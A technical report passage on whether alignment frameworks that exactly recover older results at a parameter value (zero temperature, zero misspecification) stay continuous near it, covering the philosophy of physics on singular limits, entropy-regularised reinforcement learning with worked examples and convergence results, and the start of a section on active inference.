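# Exact recovery, continuity and the order of limits in alignment theory

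## What exact recovery claims, and what continuity and the order of limits mean

Alignment theory is the branch of AI research that studies, largely through mathematics, how an artificial agent could come to pursue the goals people intend for it. Researchers in the field often propose new formal frameworks for describing how agents choose, learn, form concepts or reach agreement. They commonly defend a new framework by arguing that it contains an older, better-understood result as a special case. When one parameter takes a particular value, such as zero randomness or infinite data, the framework gives exactly the older result. This report calls that property *exact recovery* and the parameter value at which it holds the *recovery point*.

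No real system is exactly at a recovery point. A trained model makes some errors, has seen finite data and usually chooses with some randomness. In practice, it therefore matters whether the framework still gives nearly the old result when the parameter is only near the recovery point. A theorem, a counterexample or a calculation settles that question in eight cases: reinforcement learning with a term that rewards randomness; active inference, a theory of agents from neuroscience; fine-tuning language models on human preferences; inferring a person's goals from their behaviour; natural latents, a theory of shared concepts; singular learning theory, which covers models with partly redundant parameters; agreement between agents who lack common knowledge; and the world models inside nearly optimal agents.

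The standard example of a recovery claim comes from physics. In Newton's mechanics, the momentum of a body is its mass times its velocity. Special relativity divides that product by √(1 − (v/c)²), where v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light. As v/c approaches zero, the divisor approaches 1 and the relativistic formula reduces to Newton's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* treats this as a paradigm of a well-behaved limit. The two formulas differ by about 0.005% at a hundredth of the speed of light and by 0.5% at a tenth. The recovery is reassuring because these differences are small. Agreement at v = 0 is weak evidence, because both formulas give zero momentum there and many wrong formulas would too.

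The philosopher of science Heinz Post based his General Correspondence Principle on such cases. It says that an acceptable new theory has to account for the success of its predecessor. Post drew the principle from three centuries of physics and chemistry and, according to Hartmann's review of *Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics*, thought it the most important of several strategies for constructing theories. But the predecessor succeeded over a range of conditions, and exact recovery concerns a single point. A rule that gives the right answer when the parameter is zero and the number 17 otherwise also has exact recovery. It lacks *continuity at the recovery point*, the property that a small enough change in the parameter from that point changes the output by as little as one likes.

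### Agents, values and temperature

These frameworks mostly describe an agent that passes through a series of states and takes an action in each. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. After each step the agent receives a numerical *reward*, and the *value* of a policy is the expected total reward. The value of a single action is the expected total reward from taking it and then following a stated policy. Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount rate*, which many papers call the discount factor, is a number below one that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps late counts as 8.1.

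*Temperature* is the parameter that sets how random a choice is. It can also apply to a posterior, the probabilities that a learner gives to its hypotheses after seeing data. At zero temperature, only the best options remain. The word comes from statistical physics. Norton (2012) recalls in *Approximation and Idealization* that the probability density for one component of a very large thermal system to have energy E comes arbitrarily close to a constant times exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. Low energies are therefore more likely than high ones, and the difference grows as the system gets colder. Theorists of choice use the same formula with value in place of energy and the sign reversed, so that high values are more likely.

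*Misspecification* is a difference between the model a learner assumes and the process that produced its data. For example, a learner has a misspecified model if it assumes its sensor is perfect when the sensor errs once in a hundred readings. The recovery point in this example is an error rate of zero.

### Two actions and two limits

Suppose an agent has two actions to choose from, and their values differ by D. At temperature T it takes the better one with probability

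1 / (1 + exp(−D/T)).

The recovery claim is that at T = 0 this agent is perfectly rational and takes the better action with certainty. (The formula divides by zero at T = 0, so the value there has to come from a limit.)

Let D be 0.01. At T = 0.001 the agent takes the better action with probability 0.99995, but at T = 0.1 the probability is 0.525, which is close to chance. The formula depends only on the ratio D/T, so a temperature is low or high only relative to the gap between the actions, even though both of these temperatures might seem close to zero.

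If T goes to zero while D is held fixed, exp(−D/T) vanishes and the probability goes to 1. It stays at 1 when D then goes to zero. If D goes to zero first, with T held fixed, exp(−D/T) goes to 1 and the probability goes to 1/2, where it stays when T then goes to zero. These are *non-commuting limits*, meaning that the result depends on which limit is taken first. Taking T to zero first assumes that the agent's randomness is negligible compared with every difference in value it will ever face, while taking D to zero first assumes that the agent will face differences that are small compared with its randomness.

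In a *joint limit*, which lies between these extremes, both quantities shrink together along a stated path. The probability stays at 0.731 as both shrink if D always equals T, and at 0.881 if D is always twice T. Other ratios can give any number between 1/2 and 1, so "the policy at low temperature and small gaps" is ambiguous unless the path is specified.

For each fixed gap, though, the policy is continuous at T = 0. With D = 0.01, the agent picks the better action at least 99% of the time at any temperature below about 0.0022. With D = 0.0001, the temperature has to be below about 0.000022, and the required temperature approaches zero as the gap does. Convergence is *pointwise* when it holds for each problem separately, with a separate threshold for each. *Uniform convergence* is stronger because one bound on the error must hold for all problems in a class. The policy does not converge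 uniformly over all positive gaps, because at any temperature above zero, some gaps are so small that the agent picks each action about half the time.

The value behaves better. When the agent takes the worse action it gives up D, and it does so with probability 1/(1 + exp(D/T)), so its expected loss is D/(1 + exp(D/T)). Write x for D/T, and the loss becomes T times x/(1 + eˣ). That last function starts at zero, rises and sinks back towards zero. Its derivative vanishes where eˣ(x − 1) = 1, which happens at x ≈ 1.278. Putting the condition back into the function shows that its height at this peak is exactly x − 1, or about 0.278. So the expected loss never exceeds about 0.28T, whatever D is. Here is an agent at T = 0.1:

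| Gap D | Probability of the better action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.0033 |
| 0.128 | 0.782 | 0.0278 |
| 0.01 | 0.525 | 0.0048 |
| 0.001 | 0.5025 | 0.0005 |

As the gap in value between two actions shrinks, the policy moves further from the rational one, while the loss rises to a peak and then falls. The agent errs often only where its errors lose little value on its own scale. If that scale leaves out something people care about, two actions can be nearly tied for the agent but very different for everyone else. In that case, the policy's distance from the rational one is a better measure than the loss.

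Whether the warm policy converges to the rational policy as the agent cools can also depend on how one measures the distance between them. A common measure is the *KL divergence*, the expected number of extra bits or nats (units of information) needed to encode data drawn from a distribution P using predictions from another distribution Q. It is the sum over outcomes of P × log(P/Q), and it is not symmetric. If the rational policy produces the data and the warm policy predicts them, the divergence is 0.64 nats at D = 0.01 and T = 0.1, and it goes to zero as the agent cools. If the roles are swapped, the divergence is infinite at every temperature above zero, because the warm agent sometimes takes an action to which the rational policy gives probability zero.

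The policy converges uniformly again if we narrow the class of problems to those in which no gap is smaller than some fixed d > 0. The probability of the worse action is then at most exp(−d/T) in every problem. *Less is Different* (Butterfield 2011) retells a similar example, Henri Poincaré's roulette wheel. The wheel has N arcs, alternately red and black, and an unknown curve gives the probability density of its stopping place. If the slope of that curve never exceeds M, neighbouring arcs have nearly equal chances, and the probability of red tends to 1/2 as N grows. Adding up the differences between neighbours gives an error of at most about 10M/N, with positions in radians, so for any given accuracy, one N works for every curve in the class. Without the bound on the slope, no single N works for all curves, because a curve could have a sharp peak over every red arc.

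### When limits can change places

The order in which two limits are taken can change the result, even in a simple example. UCLA's *MATH 131BH notes* use an infinite table in which the entry in row m and column n is 1 if m is at most n and 0 otherwise. The entries along any row eventually stay at 1 and those down any column eventually stay at 0, so the limit is 1 if n goes to infinity first and 0 if m does.

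The Moore–Osgood theorem gives a condition that rules this out. In the version in the University of New Mexico's *The Moore-Osgood Theorem on Exchanging Limits*, two limits can be swapped if both exist pointwise and one of them is uniform. Neither limit is uniform for the two-action policy, since at any fixed temperature some gaps leave the probability near 1/2, and at any fixed gap some temperatures bring it near 1. The expected loss meets the condition because it is bounded by 0.28T, so it goes to zero in either order.

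The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so when uniformity fails, the two orders may disagree but need not. Even when they agree, the joint limit may not exist. For example, xy/(x² + y²) goes to zero when x and y are taken to zero one at a time, in either order, but it equals 1/2 along the path x = y, so it has no joint limit at the origin.

### The best value and the best choice

The contrast between a steady value and an unsteady policy also appears outside random choice. Claude Berge's maximum theorem, which Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld (2013) restate and extend, covers a wide class of optimisation problems. Suppose the payoff varies continuously with the choice and some outside parameter, and the set of available choices is compact (closed and bounded, in ordinary cases) and also varies continuously with the parameter. Then the best achievable payoff varies continuously with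 the parameter. The set of best choices is guaranteed only to be upper semicontinuous, which means that as the parameter approaches a value, the best choices cannot end up far from the set of choices that are best at that value.

Suppose an agent with no randomness forced on it takes action A with probability q and action B otherwise. Let s be the value of A minus the value of B. The best q is 0 when s is negative and 1 when s is positive, and every q from 0 to 1 is equally good when s = 0. The best payoff, measured from the value of B, is the larger of s and 0, which is continuous in s with a corner at s = 0. The best q, however, jumps from 0 to 1 as s changes from negative to positive. A policy of q = 1/2 is optimal only when s is exactly 0.

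If a change in the parameter moves the value of every action by at most e, then the action that was best before the change is at most 2e worse than the new best. This bound is often enough for someone who needs good performance, but not for someone who needs to predict the action. The theorem does not apply if the set of choices itself changes abruptly, for example because an action is available only at the recovery point.

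### Degenerate points

The tie at s = 0 is a *degenerate point*, a parameter value with a special property that all nearby values lack. Recovery points are often degenerate, because a framework tends to reduce to a simpler one exactly when one of its quantities is zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example εx² + x − 9 = 0. At ε = 0 the squared term drops out and the only solution is x = 9. For any small positive ε there are two solutions. At ε = 0.01 they are about 8.3 and −108, and at ε = 0.001 about 8.9 and −1,009. As ε shrinks, one solution moves smoothly to the recovered answer while the other goes to minus infinity, and nothing in the equation at ε = 0 indicates that this second solution exists. In the equation x² + x − 9ε = 0, by contrast, both solutions move smoothly to the solutions at ε = 0, which are 0 and −1.

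A starting probability of zero is also a degenerate case. A learner that gives a hypothesis probability zero can never raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by a factor that depends on the evidence. A learner that starts at one in a billion passes even odds after 30 observations if each one doubles the odds. The order of limits matters here too. If the evidence grows without limit before the starting probability shrinks to zero, the learner ends up certain that the hypothesis is true, while in the opposite order it ends up certain that the hypothesis is false.

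A third kind of degenerate point is one where a model stops being identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine its parameters. For example, an instrument might record an unknown quantity multiplied by a known sensitivity b, plus noise. At b = 0, no amount of data reveals the quantity. At b = 0.1, the data do reveal it, but reaching the same precision takes a hundred times as many readings as at b = 1. Identifiability is lost only at b = 0, but when data are limited, the quantity is also hard to estimate when b is close to 0.

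### The dispute in the philosophy of physics

Philosophers of physics have argued for decades about singular limits, whose endpoints differ in kind from the cases near them. The physicist Michael Berry gives an everyday example in *Singular Limits* (2002). Finding half a maggot in an apple is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third of a maggot is worse still, but finding none is not the worst case. He holds that the limits connecting physical theories are usually singular, including those from quantum to classical mechanics and from waves of light to rays.

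When two torches, each of brightness 1, shine on the same wall, everyday experience says the total brightness is 2. In the wave theory, the brightness at a point can be anything from 0 to 4, in a pattern of fringes that grows finer as the wavelength shrinks. At a typical point the brightness does not converge in this limit, but its average over any small patch converges to 2. The limit therefore recovers the everyday rule for averaged brightness, and we observe that rule only because real detectors blur the fringes.

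The philosopher Robert Batterman drew stronger conclusions. In the encyclopedia entry, Batterman writes that a theory reduces to an older one only where the limit is regular, and that some phenomena in the borderland between theories, such as the rainbow, need concepts from both. Batterman has also argued that certain phase transitions, such as boiling, depend essentially on the infinite limit, and wrote of such cases, in a passage that Butterfield quotes, that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". This view faces a difficulty because a kettle holds a finite number of molecules, as Batterman agrees.

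Butterfield replies that a weaker form of the striking behaviour already appears before the limit, and that "it is this weaker behaviour which is physically real". The argument rests on a family of continuous functions. Each equals −1 to the left of −1/N and +1 to the right of 1/N, with a straight ramp between. As N grows, the functions approach a step, which is discontinuous. Continuity is a yes-or-no property, so it is lost suddenly at infinity, even though the ramp steepens gradually and differs from the step only on a strip of width 2/N. Butterfield likens the ramp to the magnetisation of a magnet as the field on it reverses, which in a standard approximation follows a smooth curve, the hyperbolic tangent. In the two-action policy, the probability of A minus the probability of B follows the same curve and equals tanh(s/2T).

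This convergence is pointwise and not uniform, as Butterfield notes, so the reply works only for someone who can tolerate errors inside the strip. Those errors are harmless for an agent's value, but they can make a prediction of what the agent does at a near-tie wrong, because near-ties fall inside the strip. Butterfield also claims that the same treatment would work for all the similar cases in physics, but concedes that the paper does not defend so general a claim.

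Much of the later literature leans toward Butterfield's view. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025) lists five works from 2001 to 2021 that argue, against Batterman, that phase transitions do not require a system exactly at the infinite limit. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) gives the example of a magnet's susceptibility, its response to a field, which has a singularity at a critical temperature in the infinite limit. In a large finite magnet, the susceptibility stays finite at that temperature, and close to that temperature it matches the infinite-limit formula to extremely high accuracy.

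Norton warns that the limit of a property along a sequence of systems need not equal that property's value in the limit system, which matters for recovery claims. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer capsule, a cylinder with round caps, its surface-to-volume ratio tends to 2, the ratio for an infinite cylinder of the same radius. If the sphere is instead stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, its shape also approaches that infinite cylinder, but the ratio tends to 3π/4, about 2.36. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a value about 15% too low, and lengthening the ellipsoid would not remove the error.

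How common singular limits are depends on which limits one counts. Berry looks at limits between whole physical theories and finds singular ones nearly everywhere. Hooker, in a review of Batterman's book *The Devil in the Details*, considers parameters going to zero in mathematical domains generally, and judges that behaviour at zero usually does not differ suddenly from behaviour nearby.

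## Reinforcement learning with an entropy penalty as the temperature goes to zero

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The ordinary problem is to find a policy with the highest possible value, and it often has many solutions. Two policies with the same value can visit different states or run different risks, so solving the problem does not determine what the agent will do. Researchers often remove the ambiguity by penalising the agent for departing from a fixed *reference policy*, such as one that chooses uniformly at random. This variant is called entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The penalty disappears at zero temperature, leaving the ordinary problem, so zero is the recovery point.

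The agent's score at each step is

reward − τ × KL(policy, reference),

where τ is the temperature. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the actions in the current state, with the agent's policy producing the data and the reference predicting them. The agent maximises the expected sum of these scores, discounted at a rate γ. If the reference is uniform, a policy pays less the more random it is, and "entropy" in the name is a measure of that randomness.

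Let q(x, a) be the expected total score from taking action a in state x and choosing optimally afterwards, leaving out the charge for the first choice. The *soft value* of a state combines the q of its actions:

V(x) = τ log Σ ref(a|x) exp(q(x, a)/τ),

where the sum runs over actions and becomes an integral if they form a continuum. The *soft Bellman equation* then links each state to its successors:

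q(x, a) = reward + γ × (expected V of the next state).

Exactly one bounded function q solves this equation, because each application of the right-hand side brings any two candidates closer together by at least the factor γ. The optimal policy is also unique. It is the *Boltzmann–Gibbs policy*,

π(a|x) = ref(a|x) exp((q(x, a) − V(x))/τ).

With two actions and a uniform reference, this is the choice rule from the earlier two-action example, except that the values now change with the temperature.

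### The limit of the values

As τ falls, the largest q dominates the sum in the soft value. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) proved that, for any bounded reward, q rises steadily to a limit as the temperature falls. This limit can be lower than the true optimum because the limiting equation replaces the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum over actions with an essential supremum, which is the maximum after ignoring any set of actions that the reference takes with probability zero. They call a policy *reference-optimal* if its value is at least as high as this limit.

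Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 for picking exactly 1/2 and nothing otherwise. The reference policy picks uniformly. The true optimum is 1, but the reference-optimal value is 0 because a uniform draw hits 1/2 with probability zero. At any positive temperature τ, a policy that always picks 1/2 incurs an infinite penalty because its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. At τ = 0 there is no penalty. The best achievable score is therefore 0 at every positive temperature and 1 at the recovery point, τ = 0, so continuity fails there.

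A less extreme version, in which the reward of 1 covers an interval of width w around 1/2, shows where the jump comes from. The soft value is then τ log(1 − w + w exp(1/τ)). It goes to 1 if the temperature goes to zero first, and to 0 if the width goes to zero first. If both go to zero together with w = exp(−k/τ), for k between 0 and 1, it goes to 1 − k. For an interval one millionth wide, the agent switches from mostly missing the interval to mostly landing in it at a temperature of about 0.07. It lands there about 2% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at τ = 0.05.

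Jhaveri and colleagues argue that the reference-optimal value is the right target in such cases because practical methods draw continuous actions from a Gaussian or another smooth distribution, which would also select an isolated point with probability zero. This argument is good for a single point on a line but weaker when the reference leaves an action out. If the reference gives one action on a finite list probability zero, the Boltzmann–Gibbs policy never takes that action at any positive temperature, however much reward it earns, while an agent at zero temperature can take it.

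The gap closes when the list of actions is finite and the reference gives each of them positive probability. It also closes for continuous actions if the optimal q is continuous and the reference covers the whole range, because the actions near the best one are then almost as good and have positive probability. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which trains agents under safety constraints, uses this idea to show that a Boltzmann policy concentrates on the true maximisers. For any tolerance η > 0, actions that fall short of the best by more than η have weights of at most exp(−η/τ) relative to the best, and those within η/2 of it have weights of at least exp(−η/2τ). The probability of choosing an action from the first set is therefore at most exp(−η/2τ) times the ratio of the first set's size to the second's, which goes to zero with τ.

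Take any policy that is optimal for the ordinary problem, and let K be its expected discounted total divergence from the reference. Its score, meaning its value minus the penalty, is the best possible value minus τK, where τ is the temperature. The regularised optimum scores at least as well, and its value without the penalty is at least its score, so it falls short of the best value by at most τK. Müller and Cayci (2024) give this proof in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* before improving the bound. With n actions and a uniform reference, K is at most log n/(1 − γ), whatever the rewards and transitions. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the fact that entropy cannot exceed log n, and *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) uses a version that Geist and colleagues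 proved in 2019 for a wider family of penalties.

The value therefore converges uniformly over all problems with a given number of actions and a given discount rate. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 6.9τ. This bound is about 25 times the bound of 0.28τ for a single choice between two actions, because small errors and penalties add up over many steps.

### Which optimal policy the agent approaches

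In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the regularised policy also converges. Jhaveri and colleagues and Müller and Cayci identify the limit as the policy with the smallest expected discounted total divergence from the reference among all policies that are optimal for the ordinary problem. A uniform reference does not guarantee that tied actions are treated equally, because the total also counts divergence at later steps, and tied actions can lead to states where acting optimally requires different amounts of divergence.

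In one example, an agent first goes left or right for no reward, then chooses between two actions at every later step. After left, both actions always earn 1. After right, one action always earns 1 and the other earns 0. The reference policy is uniform and the discount rate is 0.9. Left and right are equally good because the agent can earn 1 at every later step either way. The discounted total of these rewards, measured from the first later step, is 10.

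After left, the agent can follow the reference and pay nothing, so the soft value is exactly 10. After right, the soft value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9V + τ log((1 + exp(−1/τ))/2).

Solving for V gives 10 − 10τ log(2/(1 + exp(−1/τ))). At the first step these values count at 0.9, so left leads right by 9τ log(2/(1 + exp(−1/τ))). The policy divides this lead by τ and exponentiates it, which makes the odds of left to right

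(2/(1 + exp(−1/τ)))⁹.

The odds are about 163 to 1 at τ = 0.5, 482 to 1 at τ = 0.2 and 511.8 to 1 at τ = 0.1, and they converge to 2⁹, or 512 to 1. After the agent chooses right, acting optimally adds log 2 of divergence at every step, and the discount weights on those steps sum to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The total penalty is therefore 9τ log 2. This penalty goes to zero with τ, but the agent's sensitivity to differences in value grows as 1/τ, so the two effects cancel.

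Finding the limit by minimizing total divergence over the optimal policies gives the same answer. If an optimal policy goes left with probability p, its total divergence is p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)) for the first choice, plus 9(1 − p) log 2 for the later ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = 9 log 2, so p/(1 − p) = 512.

For other discount rates γ, the odds are 2 to the power γ/(1 − γ). They are 2 to 1 at γ = 0.5 and about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1 at γ = 0.99. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) has a less extreme example, in which the policy that makes a small process as random as possible takes its two first actions with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The calculation above also gives odds of 2 to 1, without discounting, if one action leads to a single extra free choice between two options.

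The agent can still prefer left when the tie is not exact. Suppose going right earns a small immediate bonus D. Right is now strictly better, but at low temperatures the odds of left to right are about 512 × exp(−D/τ), so the agent mostly goes left until the temperature falls below D/(9 log 2), or about 0.16D. With D = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, it goes left almost 99% of the time. The expected loss from this choice is at most about 3.9τ, within the bound of 6.9τ, so the value is more stable than the choice, as in the two-action example.

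The preference does not require an entropy penalty. Müller and Cayci study natural policy gradient, a training method that raises the probability of an action at a rate proportional to its advantage over the current policy. In an idealised version with continuous training time and no penalty, the policy after training for time t is exactly the optimal policy at temperature 1/t, with the starting policy as the reference. An agent that starts uniform therefore ends up at 512 to 1 in the example. Early in training, it often takes the worthless action after going right, so going right has a lower value than going left. The difference at time t is 9/(1 + exp(t)). Over all of training, it adds up to 9 log 2, the logarithm of 512. In this idealisation, a finite training run on an ordinary reward thus corresponds to a positive temperature.

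### Infinite problems

For problems with infinitely many states or actions, the argument that the policies converge fails. Jhaveri and colleagues show that if the reference gives the best actions in every state a combined probability of at least p, then q is within τ × γ/(1 − γ) × log(1/p) of its limit, so the values converge. But the policy depends on q/τ, and dividing the error bound by τ leaves γ/(1 − γ) × log(1/p), which does not shrink as τ goes to zero. In the left–right example, with p = 1/2, this bound is 9 log 2, which equals the lead that produced the odds of 512 to 1.

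In that example the leftover error settles at a fixed number. Jhaveri and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policies converge in general, and they give no case where the policies fail to converge. They also warn that when there is a continuum of states, the probabilities of actions given a state may not converge even if the long-run frequencies of state–action pairs do.

The policy can fail to converge as the temperature τ goes to zero if the best actions have zero reference probability. Suppose the agent goes left or right and then picks a number between 0 and 1, after which the episode ends. The best number earns 1 on either side. After right, a fraction g of the numbers earn within g of the best reward. After left, the fraction is g(1 + ½ sin(log g)), so the side with more numbers this close to the best keeps alternating as g shrinks. The soft values at temperature τ depend mainly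 on the numbers within roughly τ of the best, so the side with the higher soft value also keeps alternating as τ falls. With a uniform reference and a discount rate of 0.9, the probability of going left oscillates between about 0.40 and 0.57, completing one cycle each time τ drops by a factor of about 535. This can happen even when the rewards are continuous in the chosen number, and the values still converge to the true optimum.

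### Two temperatures

Jhaveri and colleagues fix the problem by using two temperatures. The agent computes q at a temperature σ, then chooses its actions from the Boltzmann–Gibbs formula at a higher temperature τ. Both temperatures go to zero, σ fast enough that σ/τ also goes to zero. They call this the temperature decoupling gambit, after the chess sacrifice made for a later advantage, because the policy is suboptimal for the regularised problem at any positive temperature.

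When the optimal actions always have a reference probability of at least some p > 0, the error in q is now proportional to σ. The policy divides this error by τ, so the effect on the policy is at most of order (σ/τ) log(1/p), which vanishes. This leaves a Boltzmann–Gibbs policy whose values no longer change with the temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, the policy converges to the *optimality-filtered reference*, which is the reference policy with all suboptimal actions removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If the reference is uniform, the limiting policy chooses equally among all the optimal actions in each state.

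In the left–right example with equally good first actions, the odds become

(2/(1 + exp(−1/σ)))^(9σ/τ).

If σ = cτ for a fixed ratio c, the odds of left to right converge to 2^(9c) to 1. Here are the limits along several paths:

| Path to zero temperature | Limiting odds, left to right | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| σ first, then τ | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| σ = τ² | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| σ = τ/10 | 1.87 to 1 | 0.651 |
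| σ = τ/2 | 22.6 to 1 | 0.958 |
| σ = τ | 512 to 1 | 0.998 |
| σ = 2τ | 262,144 to 1 | 0.999996 |
| τ first, then σ | left only | 1 |

All of these limiting policies are optimal for the ordinary problem. The two limits do not commute, and the joint limit can take any value from even odds to certainty, depending on the path. The usual regularised agent follows the path σ = τ, but its definition uses a single temperature, so the choice of path is easy to miss. The repair also works in the example of the endless swings, because the odds at the first step are a bounded ratio raised to the power 0.9σ/τ and go to 1 as σ/τ goes to zero.

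The two-temperature scheme approaches its limit of equal odds slowly, however. With σ = τ², the odds in the left–right example are still 1.87 to 1 at τ = 0.1 and 1.06 to 1 at τ = 0.01, whereas the usual policy is within 0.1% of its limiting odds by τ = 0.1. So at a given small temperature, the 512-to-1 rule can describe the usual agent more accurately than the simpler rule of equal treatment describes an agent with two temperatures.

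The choice of path matters most to someone who wants to control behaviour through the reference policy. Jhaveri and colleagues consider an action that a designer wants the agent to avoid where possible but cannot forbid because it is sometimes necessary, such as using a controversial phrase. The designer gives it a low reference probability. In the two-temperature limit, the agent takes the action only where it is optimal, and rarely if other optimal actions have much higher reference probabilities. The usual limit gives no such guarantee. Suppose the unwanted action is going left, and its reference probability is 0.01 instead of 0.5. The limiting odds of left to right are then 512 × 0.01/0.99, or about 5.2 to 1, so the agent goes left about 84% of the time, although going right is also optimal. In the two-temperature limit, it goes left 1% of the time.

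### The experiments

Jhaveri and colleagues tested the difference on a problem with three states and two actions, using a uniform reference, a discount rate of 0.9 and σ = τ². They estimated both policies with soft Q-learning, an algorithm that learns q by trial and error. Both policies were bound to converge because the problem is finite, but their limits could differ. The limits were the same in two of the states, but in the third, where both actions are optimal, the two-temperature policy approached an even split while the usual policy collapsed onto one action.

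The collapse cannot be complete in exact arithmetic. With two actions and a uniform reference, an optimal policy diverges from the reference by at most log 2 per step. The left–right example has the largest possible contrast, with zero divergence after one action and log 2 at every step after the other. At a discount rate of 0.9, the limiting odds between two optimal actions are therefore at most 512 to 1, so the less favoured one keeps a probability of at least 1/513. A probability of 1/513 is too small to see on most plots, so the observed collapse is consistent with the theory, but the experiment does not show that the usual policy drops one of the optimal actions altogether.

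In a second experiment, an agent chooses between a safe action with a discounted total reward of 2 and a risky one that yields 4 or 0 with equal probability. Both are optimal because they have the same expected reward. Jhaveri and colleagues computed the full distribution of total reward at temperatures from 0.1 down to one billionth, with a discount rate of 0.5. The two schemes converged to different distributions despite the equal expected reward. With two temperatures, the estimates approached the distribution that results from choosing each optimal action with equal probability. Jhaveri and colleagues found this scheme more stable than the usual one, but they add that rounding errors can still affect it.

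They also acknowledge that their convergence theorem for the two-temperature policy is only qualitative. It guarantees that the policy and its distribution of total reward approach the limit as the temperature falls, but does not give the temperature at which either comes within a chosen distance of it. A user therefore cannot tell in advance when to stop lowering the temperature. Building the scheme into standard learning algorithms also remains to be done.

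### How fast the limit is reached

For the usual scheme in finite problems, Müller and Cayci proved that the loss in value shrinks like exp(−Δ/τ), up to a power of 1/τ, if the reference gives every action positive probability and the agent can reach every state. Here Δ is the smallest amount of total reward that an agent gives up by taking a suboptimal action once and acting optimally from then on. Their upper and lower bounds agree apart from the power of 1/τ, so the exponential part of the rate cannot be improved. Halving the temperature roughly squares a small error, whereas the older linear bound guarantees only that the error halves. In the left–right example, Δ is 1, and after going right the agent takes the worthless action with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)). The divergence between the limiting policy and the policy at temperature τ shrinks at the same rate if the limiting policy produces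 the data, but it is infinite in the other direction, as in the two-action example.

The linear bound is still needed alongside the exponential rate because it is uniform, while the exponential rate gives only pointwise convergence, since Δ depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily small. The exponential bound can also contain a large power of 1/τ. For the part of the example after going right, this factor is about (1/τ)^6.9, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the temperature falls below about 0.037, by which point the true loss is already tiny. The linear bound is therefore more useful at moderate temperatures.

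Work on other kinds of control problem has also made more progress on values than on policies. *Continuous-time reinforcement learning for optimal switching over multiple regimes* (2025) considers an agent that decides when to switch between modes of operation, and proves that the value converges to the classical one as the temperature goes to zero. In mean-field control, a planner steers a very large population, and the state is the share of its members in each condition. *Policy Iteration Convergence for Exploratory Two-State Mean-Field Control Problems* (2026) studies the vanishing-entropy limit when there are only two conditions.

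For populations with any finite number of conditions, *Entropy-Regularized Finite-State Mean Field Control* (2026) notes that the values can converge uniformly even when the planner's optimal actions do not. The actions depend on the slope of the value function, and a small error in a function does not guarantee a small error in its slope. For example, the function ε sin(x/ε) never exceeds ε in size, but its slope varies between −1 and 1 however small ε becomes.

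## Active inference and reward maximisation at zero temperature

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed to explain how brains work. Researchers now also use it to build artificial agents. Like entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, it reduces to ordinary reward maximisation at zero temperature, but the terms that vanish concern the states the agent expects to reach and what it expects to learn, rather than the randomness of its actions.

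An active inference agent has a model of how its actions lead to states of the world and how those states produce observations. Its *preferences* are also a probability distribution, with high probability on the states it wants. To choose a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, the agent looks for the lowest *expected free energy*:

G(plan) = KL(predicted states, preferred states) + ambiguity.

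The KL divergence, which the theory calls *risk*, is small when the agent expects the plan to lead to the preferred states in roughly the preferred proportions. *Ambiguity* is the expected entropy of the observations given the state, so noisy sensors raise it, and it is zero if the agent sees the state directly. An agent that is still learning its model also subtracts a *novelty* term, the information it expects to gain about the model's parameters. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the formula with all three terms.

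Reward enters through the preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, make the preferred probability of a state proportional to exp(reward/T), where T is the temperature. With these preferences, and no novelty term, minimising G is the same as maximising

expected reward + T × (entropy of future states − ambiguity).

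Many authors define the preferences over observations instead of states. The bracket then becomes the *information gain*, which is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state from the observations. T multiplies the bracket in both versions, so only the reward is left as T goes to zero.

### What the theorems prove

Da Costa and colleagues ask when such an agent is *Bellman optimal*, meaning that it earns the highest possible expected total reward from every state at every time. They assume that there are finitely many states, actions and steps, and that the agent knows the reward function and the probabilities of moving between states. If the agent cannot see the state, they also assume that its inference about the state is exact.

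The first result is a lemma that, as T goes to zero, any plan that minimises expected free energy also has the highest expected reward of all plans. This holds because the reward term is divided by T, so it grows without limit while the entropy and ambiguity stay bounded.

The second result is that, in the limit, the standard scheme for choosing actions is Bellman optimal for a planning horizon of one step, but not in general for longer ones. The scheme weights each plan by exp(−G), adds up the weights of all plans that begin with the same action, and takes the action with the largest total.

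The following example shows why. Going left leads to a red or a green room with equal probability, where pressing the button of the matching colour earns 1 and pressing the other earns nothing. Going right leads to a room where either button earns 0.7. The best policy is to go left and press the matching button, which earns 1. But a plan has to fix the button in advance, so every plan that starts by going left has an expected reward of only 0.5. The standard agent therefore goes right at low temperatures, and lowering the temperature further does not change this.

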